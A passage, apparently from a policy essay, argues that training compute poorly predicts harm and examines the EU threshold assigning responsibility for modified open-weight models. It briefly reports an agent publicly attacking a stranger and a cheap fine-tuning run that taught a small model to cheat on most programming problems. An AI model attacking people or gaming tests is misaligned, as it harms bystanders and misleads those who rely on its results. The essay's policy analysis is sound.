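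Compute is also a poor guide to harm that doesn't depend on new skills. MJ Rathbun's owner is not known to have trained anything, yet the agent publicly attacked a stranger. A $43 run taught a small model to cheat on most of its programming problems. The damage such a model can do depends on the work and accounts its owner gives it.

When someone modifies a model using less than a third of its original training compute, the EU leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. The Commission justifies this threshold partly by arguing that developers can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger changes, which implies that they should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. OpenAI's study is one example of how to do that. But OpenAI can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so its August 2025 estimate also has to hold for people who train the model years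 later with much better coding agents.
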